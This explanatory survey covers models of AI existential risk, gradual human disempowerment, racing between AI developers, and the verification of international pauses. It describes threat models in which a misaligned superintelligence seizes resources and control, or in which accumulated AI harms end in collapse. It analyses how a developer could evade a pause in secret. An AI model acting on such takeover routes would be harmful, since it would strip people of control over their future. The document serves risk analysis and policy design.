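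The fee equals everything the developer would expect to gain if it learned nothing new, and the regulator counts this revenue as a benefit. This can make the 2024 rule more permissive. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −50, at a 20 percent chance of harm, deployment is worth −2 to society and 3 to the developer. A regulator who collects the 3 as a fee counts a net gain of 1 and allows full deployment. In the 2026 model, revenue does not count, so the cap would be zero. The 2026 assumption seems more appropriate if a catastrophe would leave nobody to spend the revenue.

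### What the theorems assume

Both papers assume that technology cannot go backward. Koh and Sanguanmoo defend this assumption for research by pointing out that people who have learned to build bombs will always know how. The assumption fits deployment less well, because a company can often withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers. The theorems do not cover that case.

The proof also requires that the regulator know nothing that the developer doesn't. A regulator that oversees several companies might learn of a near miss at one of them that the others haven't heard about. The other developers would then be deciding whether to continue with less information than the regulator has, and the proof would no longer hold. The regulator could make the assumption true again by sharing what it knows, if secrecy rules allow it.

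The guarantee protects society whatever the developer knows or wants, but not if the regulator misjudges the danger. The cap depends on the regulator's initial beliefs. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a study of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of extreme AI risks differ by a factor of about 100. With the payoffs in the example and no prospect of learning more, a regulator who put the chance of harm at 0.2 percent would allow full deployment, and one who put it at 20 percent would allow none.

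## Harm that builds up without a single catastrophe

Every rule so far assumes that people can tell whether a catastrophe has happened. Accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms add up to an existential catastrophe, breaks that assumption.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *The Precipice*, Ord defines a catastrophe as a single event, which excludes a series of events that is bad only in total. He writes that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes this passage in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* as an explicit statement of the conventional view. On that view, the danger is a misaligned superintelligence that takes control abruptly. It acquires computers, then factories and energy supplies, and each gain makes the next easier.

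Kasirzadeh describes another route, in which many AI systems each do limited damage in one part of society. The damage spreads to connected parts, where separate harms make each other worse, and society gradually loses its ability to repair itself. Eventually, a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and few citizens trust them. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other. Regional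 conflicts grow into larger wars.

The story illustrates the theory poorly, because a blackout across three continents would be a disaster even for healthy societies. An ordinary recession or a bad harvest would have been a better trigger, since the theory is that the earlier damage matters more than the final shock.

### Losing influence without a collapse

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a process that does not require a collapse. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. If AI takes over these roles, people lose the influence that came with being needed.

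A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has good reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. One funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has much less reason to represent them. AI also gives that government more power over what citizens see and believe, which makes it harder for them to organize and resist.

Harm can build up this way without any AI system rebelling. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They think the process could end in human extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources.

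The process could begin before AI can replace people entirely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. If the assistants pull a team's output away from what people value, but the team still wins because it is faster, a growing share of important work will drift the same way.

People could remain numerous and rich while losing control of their future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence over where civilization is going, and they have no realistic way of ever getting it back. The second condition separates an existential catastrophe from a long but recoverable setback. Applying either condition requires judging which kinds of influence matter, and whose.

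### Whether the damage would compound

One objection is that humanity has survived the collapse of many civilizations. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the same connections carry money and vaccines, and most of those economies recovered, so the pandemic is evidence too that societies can repair themselves.

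The disagreement comes down to whether damage weakens the ability to repair damage. A small model with invented numbers shows why this matters. Let x be the damage to society's institutions, from 0 (none) to 1 (total). AI adds new harm at a rate of a per year, and people repair some of the existing damage:

change in x per year = a − 0.4 × x × (1 − x).

More damage gives people more to repair, but leaves fewer working institutions to do it. If a is 0.064, damage that starts below 0.8 settles at 0.2. If damage starts above 0.8, repair can't keep up and damage grows until nothing works.

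Now suppose that *a* rises to 0.11. Repair never exceeds 0.1 a year, so damage climbs from 0.2 to 0.8 in about 34 years. For half of that time it is between 0.4 and 0.6 and grows so slowly that it may seem to have stabilized. Society recovers if people bring *a* back down to 0.064 before damage passes 0.8. A year later, that reduction is no longer enough, and they would have to cut the harm much further. Nothing marks this point of no return, because damage is then growing by 0.046 a year, exactly as fast as it was at the start.

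If damage did not impair repair, the factor (1 − x) would disappear. Damage would level off at 0.275 and fall again once the harm fell. Supporting the accumulative hypothesis therefore requires evidence that damaged institutions get worse at repairing themselves. Kasirzadeh cites research on power grids and automated trading, in which one failure overloads or misleads other parts of the network. Those failures can spread within minutes or hours, so they are weak evidence about how courts and parliaments decay over decades.

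Another objection is that the theory is too complex to predict anything. Kasirzadeh answers that complexity is a reason to monitor society for early warning signs, and proposes simulations to find out how the harms interact. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't make the hypothesis more likely to be true.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh and Kulveit, points out that both accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, people would keep more of their economic value and have longer to adapt. But a stall might only slow the buildup of harm, because companies and governments could keep finding new uses for the systems they already had.

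### Whether people would correct course

A slow process also leaves many chances to intervene. If most voters noticed they were losing influence and cared, they could elect a government that limited the use of AI. This is a serious objection to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, and replies to it mostly concern whether people would notice in time and still be able to act.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decline too subtly for anyone to notice before people have given up their authority. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an online essay, asks whether a society that already reasons badly about public questions could recognize the problem and agree on a response. Laws also change little unless officials, police and soldiers carry them out, and AI may take over those jobs too.

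Giving everyone an AI that faithfully represents their interests might help, as one contributor suggested in an online discussion, *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*. One of Kulveit's coauthors replied that even perfectly faithful AIs wouldn't necessarily solve collective action problems, in which each person gains from doing something that hurts everyone if all do it. A worker's AI might correctly advise them that automation will weaken workers as a group, but that they should use it anyway. But these AIs could also help people negotiate binding agreements, so the reply shows only that the proposal might not be enough.

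### What happens to the hazard rate

The route Kasirzadeh describes ends with a shock, and because the collapse happens on a particular date, it may well count as decisive by Ord's definition. Kasirzadeh's claim is about what causes the collapse, so it can be true even if Ord's definition is right.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a healthy society and a badly weakened one face the same serious shocks, which arrive once every ten years on average. One shock in 1,000 would destroy the healthy society beyond recovery, and one in five would do the same to the weakened one. The hazard rate λ is 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.01 percent a year, for the healthy society and 2 percent a year for the weakened one. Over a century, the probability of catastrophe is 1 percent for the healthy society and 86 percent for the weakened one.

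A hazard rate, λ, can still describe this risk, but it depends on accumulated damage as well as on AI capability, A. Two societies with the same AI can therefore face very different risks, and repairing institutions lowers λ without slowing AI.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to fit into the formulas because the catastrophe may have no specific date. We could define λ as the rate at which societies pass the point of no return, but nobody would see that moment, so the absence of a visible disaster would prove little. A planner can still rank courses of action by expected value, but multiplying a benefit by a survival probability Q no longer captures the loss. The planner has to compare whole paths, including how much influence people have in each decade.

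### Effects that come late

Even a catastrophe with a clear date may come long after people have made it inevitable. The hidden-threshold example left out such delays, but *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) includes them. In its model, passing an unknown threshold triggers a catastrophe that occurs after a random delay, and the planner sees only the catastrophe. The paper's main examples are climate change and pandemics. For instance, the Greenland ice sheet may already have passed the temperature at which catastrophic melting becomes unavoidable.

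They call the probability that past actions have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it hasn't occurred yet, the legacy of the past. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the threshold lies below the level society has just reached, and that the delay averages ten years. After t years without a catastrophe, the legacy is

L = 0.2e^(−0.1t) / (0.8 + 0.2e^(−0.1t)).

L falls from 20 percent at the start to 18 percent after one year, 8 percent after ten and 3 percent after twenty. While society stays at that level, the hazard rate is L divided by the average delay, so it starts at 2 percent a year. A society that stops advancing may have to wait decades to find out whether it stopped in time.

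How fast society reaches a level affects what people know when they get there. If society had risen steadily to the same level over 20 years, the legacy on arrival would be about 10 percent instead of 20, because the effects of the earlier increases would have had time to appear. The eventual chance of catastrophe at that level is 20 percent either way, but the slower society has more opportunity to prepare or change its plans.

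The best response to a high legacy depends on how much retreating would reduce the damage. Liski and Salanié compare the planner to a skater on thin ice. A skater who turns back after the first crack still falls in, but closer to the shore. A higher legacy calls for a sharper retreat if retreating greatly reduces the damage, but for less caution if it does little good, since people may as well enjoy the benefits while they last. After a retreat, people can advance again as years pass without a disaster, sometimes beyond the point where they turned back.

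For AI, retreat could mean that people take back from AI some of the work of power companies or courts, so that a later failure does less harm. If that is possible, the suspicion that it is already too late is a reason to start retreating. The model may also be too pessimistic for accumulating harm, because it includes no warning signs before the catastrophe and no way to stop one that is under way.

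### Why judging one step at a time fails

A decision-maker could know all of this and still go too far. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagines a man who wears a device that passes electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 to 1,000, and adjacent settings feel exactly the same. Each week he may stay where he is or move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move back down. He has a reason to advance each week, yet after 1,000 weeks of advancing he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

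His preferences form a loop, because he prefers each setting to the one below it but prefers 0 to 1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls such preferences intransitive. No expected utility calculation can represent them, because it would have to assign each setting a higher utility than the one below it and still assign 1,000 a lower utility than 0.

He could avoid the trap by considering the whole series of steps first. If he would pay $20 million to avoid setting 1,000, then each of the thousand steps costs him $20,000 on average, twice what he receives for it, even though he can't feel the difference. He would never discover this cost by comparing one setting with the next.

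Chrisoula Andreou's *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2006) shows that a united and well-informed community could harm itself through environmental damage, even without the conflict people often blame, between those who profit from pollution and those who suffer from it. The community might value both its health and some luxury whose production releases carcinogens. One more month of production makes no noticeable difference to anyone's health, but decades of it do. Perfect cooperation among AI developers would therefore not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

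A limit on the risk of each step does not limit the total risk. The same is true of Jones's threshold, which applies to a single decision to adopt AI. If a government accepts fifty reforms, each with a 1 percent chance of permanent disaster, the total risk is about 39 percent. A 1 percent monthly cap would allow the same total over fifty months. To keep the total risk of the fifty reforms to 5 percent, the government would have to limit the risk of each to about 0.1 percent.

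This arithmetic assumes that each reform still carries a 1 percent risk after the earlier ones have gone well. If all fifty risks had a single shared cause, such as a flaw that exists in every copy of an AI system or in none, the total risk could be as low as 1 percent. It could exceed 39 percent if each reform made the later ones more dangerous and nobody updated the estimates.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a similar problem for moral theories that absolutely forbid killing innocent people but allow killing an attacker to save lives. Two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop either skier is to shoot. Nobody knows whether the skiers mean harm. Suppose a rule allows shooting someone whose chance of being innocent is below 5 percent, and each skier independently has a 4 percent chance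 of being innocent. The rule allows shooting either skier, but it forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 7.8 percent. If one bullet could hit both skiers, the verdict might depend on whether the shooter used one bullet or two.

Steps that carry existential risk all endanger the same future. A defender of the rule therefore can't argue, as they could about the skiers, that we should judge each case separately because each innocent death would be a separate wrong. A limit of 1 percent per reform would forbid a single reform with a 20 percent risk, but would allow the same reform split into 23 parts.

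### Fifty offices

To compare the remedies, suppose a government has 50 offices and can hand their decisions to AI at a rate of one office a month. Each handover brings a benefit of 1. The offices also check each other. For example, a court can overrule the tax office, and an auditor can expose them both. These checks weaken as AI takes over more offices, so assume the expected harm from handing over n offices is 0.02 × n².

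| Offices run by AI | Benefit | Harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 20 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 40 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A trial in any single office would find a harm of only 0.02. Adding up the results of 50 separate trials would give a total harm of 1, when the true figure is 50. A government that instead measured how much each new handover added to the total harm would stop at 25 offices, because the 26th adds 1.02 in harm and only 1 in benefit. But if harm took a year to appear, the government would have handed over 38 offices before it learned this. If harm took two years, it would have handed over all 50.

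The government could set a total budget by capping the number of offices that AI may ever run. It wouldn't know that 25 is the best number, and the University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) notes that the reasons for choosing a particular limit are often too vague to rule out a slightly higher one. But having a cap matters much more than the exact number. Any cap from 15 to 35 offices achieves at least 84 percent of the best possible result, while having no cap achieves nothing. If there might be a point of no return, the government should choose from the lower end of that range, because it can raise a low cap later but may be unable to undo the effects of a high one.

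The budget also has to cover the whole process, because a limit of ten offices a year would still let the government automate all 50 in five years. The government should count the decisions and checks it hands over as well as the offices. Otherwise, a ministry could merge ten offices into one and automate them as a single unit.

A government could guard against gradually handing power to AI by binding itself in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before his ship reached the Sirens. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a retirement plan that requires a month's notice to leave and charges a penalty for early withdrawals. The government could similarly pass a law that reserves courts, elections and the armed forces for people, and require two votes held a year apart to change it. Officials who were persuaded to hand over just one more office to AI then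 couldn't do so without those votes.

Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012) doubt that people need such firm plans. Someone who takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web doesn't have to decide in advance when to stop, as long as they stop in time to finish the memo. Leaving the stopping point open works better for one person than for a government, where a different official may approve each handover and expect a successor to stop.

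A commitment can also fail if AI already drafts the laws and advises the judges who would enforce it, so the government should make the commitment before giving AI those roles. The commitment may preserve a mistake if AI turns out to be a better judge than people. Later governments must still want to keep the commitment, which is the problem of time-consistency.

**Regular review of the whole course.** Every ten handovers, the government could compare its situation with where it began. In the example, this comparison alone would allow far too many handovers, because running 40 offices with AI is still better than running none with it. The government also has to compare its situation with all the points in between. It would then find that 40 offices are worse than 30, and could take some back if it still had people who knew how to do the work.

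Quinn's self-torturer shows the limits of review. He can compare every setting on the dial each week, so he knows exactly where he is heading, but he can't go back and has no rule for when to stop. Delayed harm makes reviews even less reliable. Reviews are most useful if they also test whether people can still take over, for example by having human staff run an office without AI for a week. If they can't, the government has lost a realistic way of restoring human control there, even if no harm has appeared yet.

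Kasirzadeh recommends a network of oversight bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. Someone would also need the authority to halt handovers in every sector, because each body might find the risk in its own sector acceptable even when the combined risk is too high.

In this example, the budget helps most because it gives a good result even with a poorly chosen cap and doesn't require anyone to detect harm in time. It needs a commitment that prevents individual offices from each raising the cap. Reviewers can correct the cap, and they should be able to lower it quickly but raise it only after enough time has passed for delayed harm to appear.

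## Several developers sharing one risk

A government can limit what its own offices hand over to AI, but nobody decides how fast competing AI companies move. Each company keeps much of the gain from moving faster, while its rivals and the public bear most of the added risk. The companies therefore tend to move faster than they would if they decided together.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three companies each have a future worth 100. If one speeds up, its better chance of leading the market is worth 3 to it and takes 1.5 from each rival. The extra speed also adds 2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three. The company gains 3 and loses 2, so it speeds up, and each rival loses 3.5. If all three speed up, the gains in market position cancel out and each company loses about 6. All three would prefer the slower pace, but any company that slowed down alone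 would be worse off. Even if the three decided jointly, they would leave out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

Formal work on this problem begins with *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). In their model, developers choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the prize for finishing first weakens their reasons to be careful. Each developer chooses only once, so the model can't show how rivals respond to each other during a race.

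Those responses matter because some developers say they would slow down if others did. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two chief executives who spoke at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked about a pause that every competitor would join, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that it would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

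### How far rivals go before they stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops can never resume. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The only danger is step risk from the leading firm's advances, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped.

A firm keeps developing as long as a little more capability would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it adds. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if each firm immediately sees the other stop, the leading firm always stops between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had stayed at its starting capability. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to stop. This belief makes advancing look more profitable than it is, because a rival that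 keeps up cancels the gain in market share.

In one of the paper's examples, the market grows at a rate of 30 percent per unit of capability, and the more advanced firm gets a larger share of it. The hazard starts at 0.2 per unit of capability and grows at a rate of 40 percent per unit. The table shows what the paper's formulas give for these numbers.

| | Capability at which development stops | Probability of disaster by then |
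|---|---|---|
| Both firms bound to stop at the same level | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit for competing firms | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit for competing firms | 3.5 | 78% |

Firms bound to stop together would count only the market's growth, so they would stop when the hazard reached 0.3. A competing firm that is level with its rival also counts the share it could take, which raises its limit to 0.8. In the paper's equilibrium for a contest like this one, where neither firm can do better by changing only its own plan, both firms continue to the upper limit. The two limits hold for a wide class of profits and hazards, but their values depend on the example.

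Competitors stop at the upper limit because each can see what the other does. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and then have no reason to continue.

### Slow monitoring and distrust

If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind during the delay, and the danger continues. When the delay is long enough, racing until disaster is an equilibrium, although there are still equilibria in which both firms stop. When the delay is short, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still prefer to stop second, so they may pass the upper limit, but the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

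How long a delay is too long depends on how dangerous racing is. In another example from the paper, the hazard is 1 per unit of time, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium only if the average delay exceeds 15 units. The chance of surviving a race of that length is about 1 in 3 million. When racing is this dangerous, a developer can benefit from stopping first even if monitoring is very slow.

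Distrust is a greater obstacle. Suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops, whatever the danger. Using the same example with an average delay of 2 units, the paper's formulas give these results:

- If each firm is less than 9 percent confident that its rival is willing to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, willing firms may either stop at once or race forever.
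- Above 17 percent, the chance that two willing firms race forever has an upper bound, which falls as confidence rises. At 50 percent confidence it is about 4 percent.

These thresholds are low because racing in the example is extremely dangerous. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, any confidence below 38 percent would make disaster certain.

Better monitoring can also backfire. If two firms plan to stop on the same day, each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and faster news reduces what each loses by waiting. In the original example, at about 8 percent confidence, shortening the average delay below 2.3 units makes the plan to stop together fail, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 0.6. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm between rivals who barely trust each other, though most of the benefit of fast monitoring returns when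 trust is higher.

### If the danger continues after firms stop

Fudenberg and Koh also consider state risk, where the danger remains at its highest level so far even after both firms stop. A firm then compares the growth in its profits with

(increase in λ) / (r + λ).

Suppose the next advance would permanently add 1 percentage point to the yearly hazard, and r is 3 percent. If the hazard is now 1 percent a year, the firm continues only if the advance raises its profits by more than 0.01/0.04, or 25 percent. If the hazard is already 12 percent a year, a gain of 7 percent is enough. Firms in the more dangerous world have less expected future profit to lose, so they take more risk. This is the competitive version of Thorstad's point that a high recurring risk lowers the value of reducing it. Under pure step risk, a higher hazard instead makes firms stop sooner.

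If firms can resume development after stopping, they could race past the upper limit because each expects the other to restart. The threat of a restart could also persuade both to stop much earlier.

### Racing or keeping pace with safety

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can slow down, pause and resume at any time. Safety research and institutions steadily raise the capability threshold below which AI is harmless. When the leading firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms face a hazard that depends on the size of the gap. The hazard is therefore a state risk, which a pause can eventually remove by letting the threshold catch up. In this model, pacing means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

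In one example, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 per unit of its own capability and shrink at a rate of 1 per unit of its rival's. The threshold rises at half the maximum speed of capability, so racing adds an extra half unit of capability per unit of time. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1 in growth. The outcome depends on how the hazard of racing compares with these two numbers:

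| Hazard of racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Only pacing |

(The hazard here is the constant rate that would make racing as unattractive as the actual, rising one.)

At a hazard of 0.9, firms that start level at the threshold get 0.40 each if they both pace and 0.345 each if they both race, so both prefer pacing. But a firm that has a small lead and slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340. Each firm therefore races if it expects the other to, and the firms need a way to change these expectations more than their incentives. At a hazard of 0.4, racing is more profitable for both, so a promise to pace would fail even if they trusted each other completely.

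Higher risk, more patient firms and faster safety progress all favor pacing. None of them guarantees pacing in the middle range, or when capability is already far above the threshold. In the latter case, safety would take so long to catch up that the firms race, even if they would have paced from a better starting point.

Companies also use models internally before they release them, so a rival may find out late that a competitor has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is possible with any such lag when the hazard is high, and never possible when it is low. In the middle range, pacing is possible only if the lag is short enough. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, their formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time. By then a firm that had secretly raced would be about 0.3 units ahead, and its profits would be 36 percent higher than if its rival had kept level.

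They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on internal progress. In this model, faster news makes pacing easier without the drawback it has in *Racing to Ruin*, because the firms are already pacing and know each other to be rational. They use the news to catch a firm that cheats rather than to confirm that an unknown rival has stopped.

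### The prize and the shared hazard

Gan quantifies the harm from racing by adding competition to the takeoff model from the earlier sections. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future of all three. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds, and a one-year lead over two equal rivals raises its chance of winning from 33 to 55 percent.

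If one rule slowed all three labs, no lab's odds of finishing first would change. A month's delay would cost each lab only the wait for its profits, which lowers their value by 0.25 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent a year. The labs would therefore agree to any delay that lowered the cumulative hazard, H, by more than 0.0025 for each month of delay.

A lab deciding alone to delay by a month loses the same 0.25 percent, plus about 2.5 percent from its worse odds of winning. Its delay removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three labs would, and it ignores the benefit to its rivals. It will therefore slow down only if a month's delay by everyone would lower H by three times 0.0275, or about 0.083. At full speed in this scenario, such a delay lowers H by just that amount, so the labs stay at full speed.

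The table separates the contest for the prize from the shared hazard. One scenario uses the AI Futures Project's figure of a 75 percent risk at full speed, and the other uses 25 percent. In both, safety research gets 5 percent of computing power. Some of the entries follow from Gan's formulas.

| | Months, 75% scenario | Probability of catastrophe | Months, 25% scenario | Probability of catastrophe |
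|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 18 | 75% | 18 | 25% |
| Speed no longer helps win the prize | 55 | 12% | 33 | 10% |
| Each lab counts all the harm from its own research | 37 | 33% | 37 | 8% |
| One common rule for all labs | 69 | 5.8% | 48 | 3.8% |

Removing either the contest or the shared hazard slows the labs a great deal, because the two causes multiply each other. The contest's share of the extra risk therefore depends on which cause one removes first. In the 75 percent scenario, removing the contest first gives it a share of 91 percent, and removing it second gives 39 percent, for an average of 65 percent. In the 25 percent scenario, the average is 44 percent, which leaves 56 percent for the shared hazard.

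These figures can't show that competition for a prize drives real companies, because Gan assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research and then chooses the strength of the contest that would make them do so. If early arrival mattered half as much, the same three labs would take 29 months and run a 49 percent risk. If the risk at full speed were below about 12 percent, no contest of this kind would produce the assumed behavior.

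There is also some reason to doubt the 69-month figure. Under the common rule, labs spend only 0.06 percent of their computing power on capability research, yet their total still doubles every six months. By the end they would have about 2,900 times as much as at the start, and it is hard to see who would pay for it. The rule also maximizes the labs' joint profits, so it leaves out customers' losses from waiting and the public's gains in safety. If the labs could delay by at most 12 months, the best common rule would take 30 months and leave a 47 percent risk.

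### More labs, one careful lab, and shared research

Adding competitors usually makes the problem worse. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. In Gan's 75 percent scenario, where each new lab brings its own computing power, going from two labs to four cuts development time from about 28 months to under 15 and raises the risk from 53 percent to 81 percent.

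This calculation assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, additional labs may each slow down, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five labs. That is an argument against breaking up AI companies, though having fewer companies would also concentrate power more, which the model doesn't include.

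A careful lab can't do much alone. If one of the three cuts its research to the 0.06 percent that a common rule would require, its rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. The rivals slow down only because the prize is fairly large compared with what every surviving lab keeps. With a smaller prize, they could respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

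Publishing research might work better. If every lab immediately shared all its findings about capabilities, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its research added to the common frontier. Gan shows that the labs would then choose the same pace as under a common rule, without anyone having to enforce it.

Real open-source releases fall far short of this ideal because they come late, which gives the publisher a head start, and because labs keep some research private. Each lab would have a reason to hide its best findings, so somebody would still have to enforce publication. Shared findings also reach foreign rivals, and the model's hazard includes misaligned AI but not misuse of what the labs publish. Disclosing how much each developer spends on capability research would avoid some of these dangers, but it wouldn't remove the contest between them.

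### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and of the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

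Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as before. It could still lower risk by making labs do more safety work. Suppose, generously, that the accord raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of every lab's computing power. In the 75 percent scenario, racing labs would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk would fall to 54 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 percent. If audits instead made safety research 25 percent more productive, the risk would fall to 63 percent at an unchanged pace, but faster racing would raise it to 66 percent.

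Under the assumptions of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safer models could make matters worse. In the example above, firms facing a hazard of 0.9 may agree to pace and avoid all the danger. If better controls halved the hazard to 0.45, only the racing equilibrium would remain, and both firms would face that hazard permanently. Audits that sped up safety progress would have the opposite effect. If the threshold rose at 70 percent of the maximum speed of capability instead of 50 percent, only the pacing equilibrium would remain at a hazard of 0.9. The comparison shows why safety controls are a poor substitute for an agreement on speed, though one example is not enough reason to oppose them.

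The accord's audits might help more by providing information. If auditors told every signatory how advanced the others' internal models were, that would shorten the lag that makes secret racing attractive, and regular meetings could build trust. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. Making the same four promises compulsory would still let each lab choose how fast to develop AI.

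### How long a pause between countries could last

A rule binding on every American lab would not apply to foreign labs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country that starts six months behind. If the leading country's labs followed the 0.06 percent rule, the rival would overtake them after about 14 months. If they instead chose the constant pace that best balanced global risk against delay while staying ahead, the risk in the 75 percent scenario would be 57 percent, and more than half of it would come from the rival.

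The two countries could agree to pause together, but each would be tempted to advance in secret. In the paper's main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a secret advance that succeeds is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. If the other country detects the advance in time, it restarts its own program and the race resumes. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of detection, q, satisfies

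3.2 × (1 − q) + 1 × q ≤ 2.5,

which means that q must be at least 32 percent. Inspectors need to achieve this before the cheater catches up with the leader's paused program.

At first they have 12 months, twice the follower's original lag, because the follower has been getting about 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and this help fades as it approaches a leader that has stopped. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret program that starts later runs faster. The time available falls to 8.6 months one year into the pause and 5.7 months after two years, although neither country's visible capability has changed.

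With less time, inspectors have to search harder. In the example, enough monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 0.86 at the start of the pause and by 1.80 after two years. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so after month 18.9 the monitoring takes away more than cooperation adds.

| Change from the main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
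| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| A restart takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months, not six | 10.9 |

Under a plan published by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause for five years. An agreement would be harder to reach between more equal rivals. A follower six months behind the leader but with as much computing power would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and in that case the countries could agree only if monitoring became cheaper.

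Gan stresses that the dates are not forecasts. The payoffs are assumed and imply lower risks than those in the takeoff model that supplies the catch-up times. With that model's risks in the 75 percent scenario, an open race is so dangerous that the leader would at first rather let a cheater win than restart the race. The threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In the 25 percent scenario, racing is less dangerous, so the countries gain less from cooperation and could sustain it for only a few days at the main example's monitoring cost.

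If the countries limited new computing power as well as research, the time inspectors have to find a secret program would shrink more slowly. It shrinks only because such a program could use more chips each month, so a pause that also froze the stock of chips would leave inspectors as much time at the end as at the beginning. Inspectors would have to count chips and data centers, which are easier to find than a hidden training run.

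## Ceilings, deadlines and pauses as rules for developers

Inspectors can count chips, but a rule for pacing AI also has to specify what developers may do with them. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support the development of tools for pacing, without settling on a rule. The AI Futures Project responded with four:

| Rule | Example | What an overseer must observe |
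|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | That no chips train or improve models |
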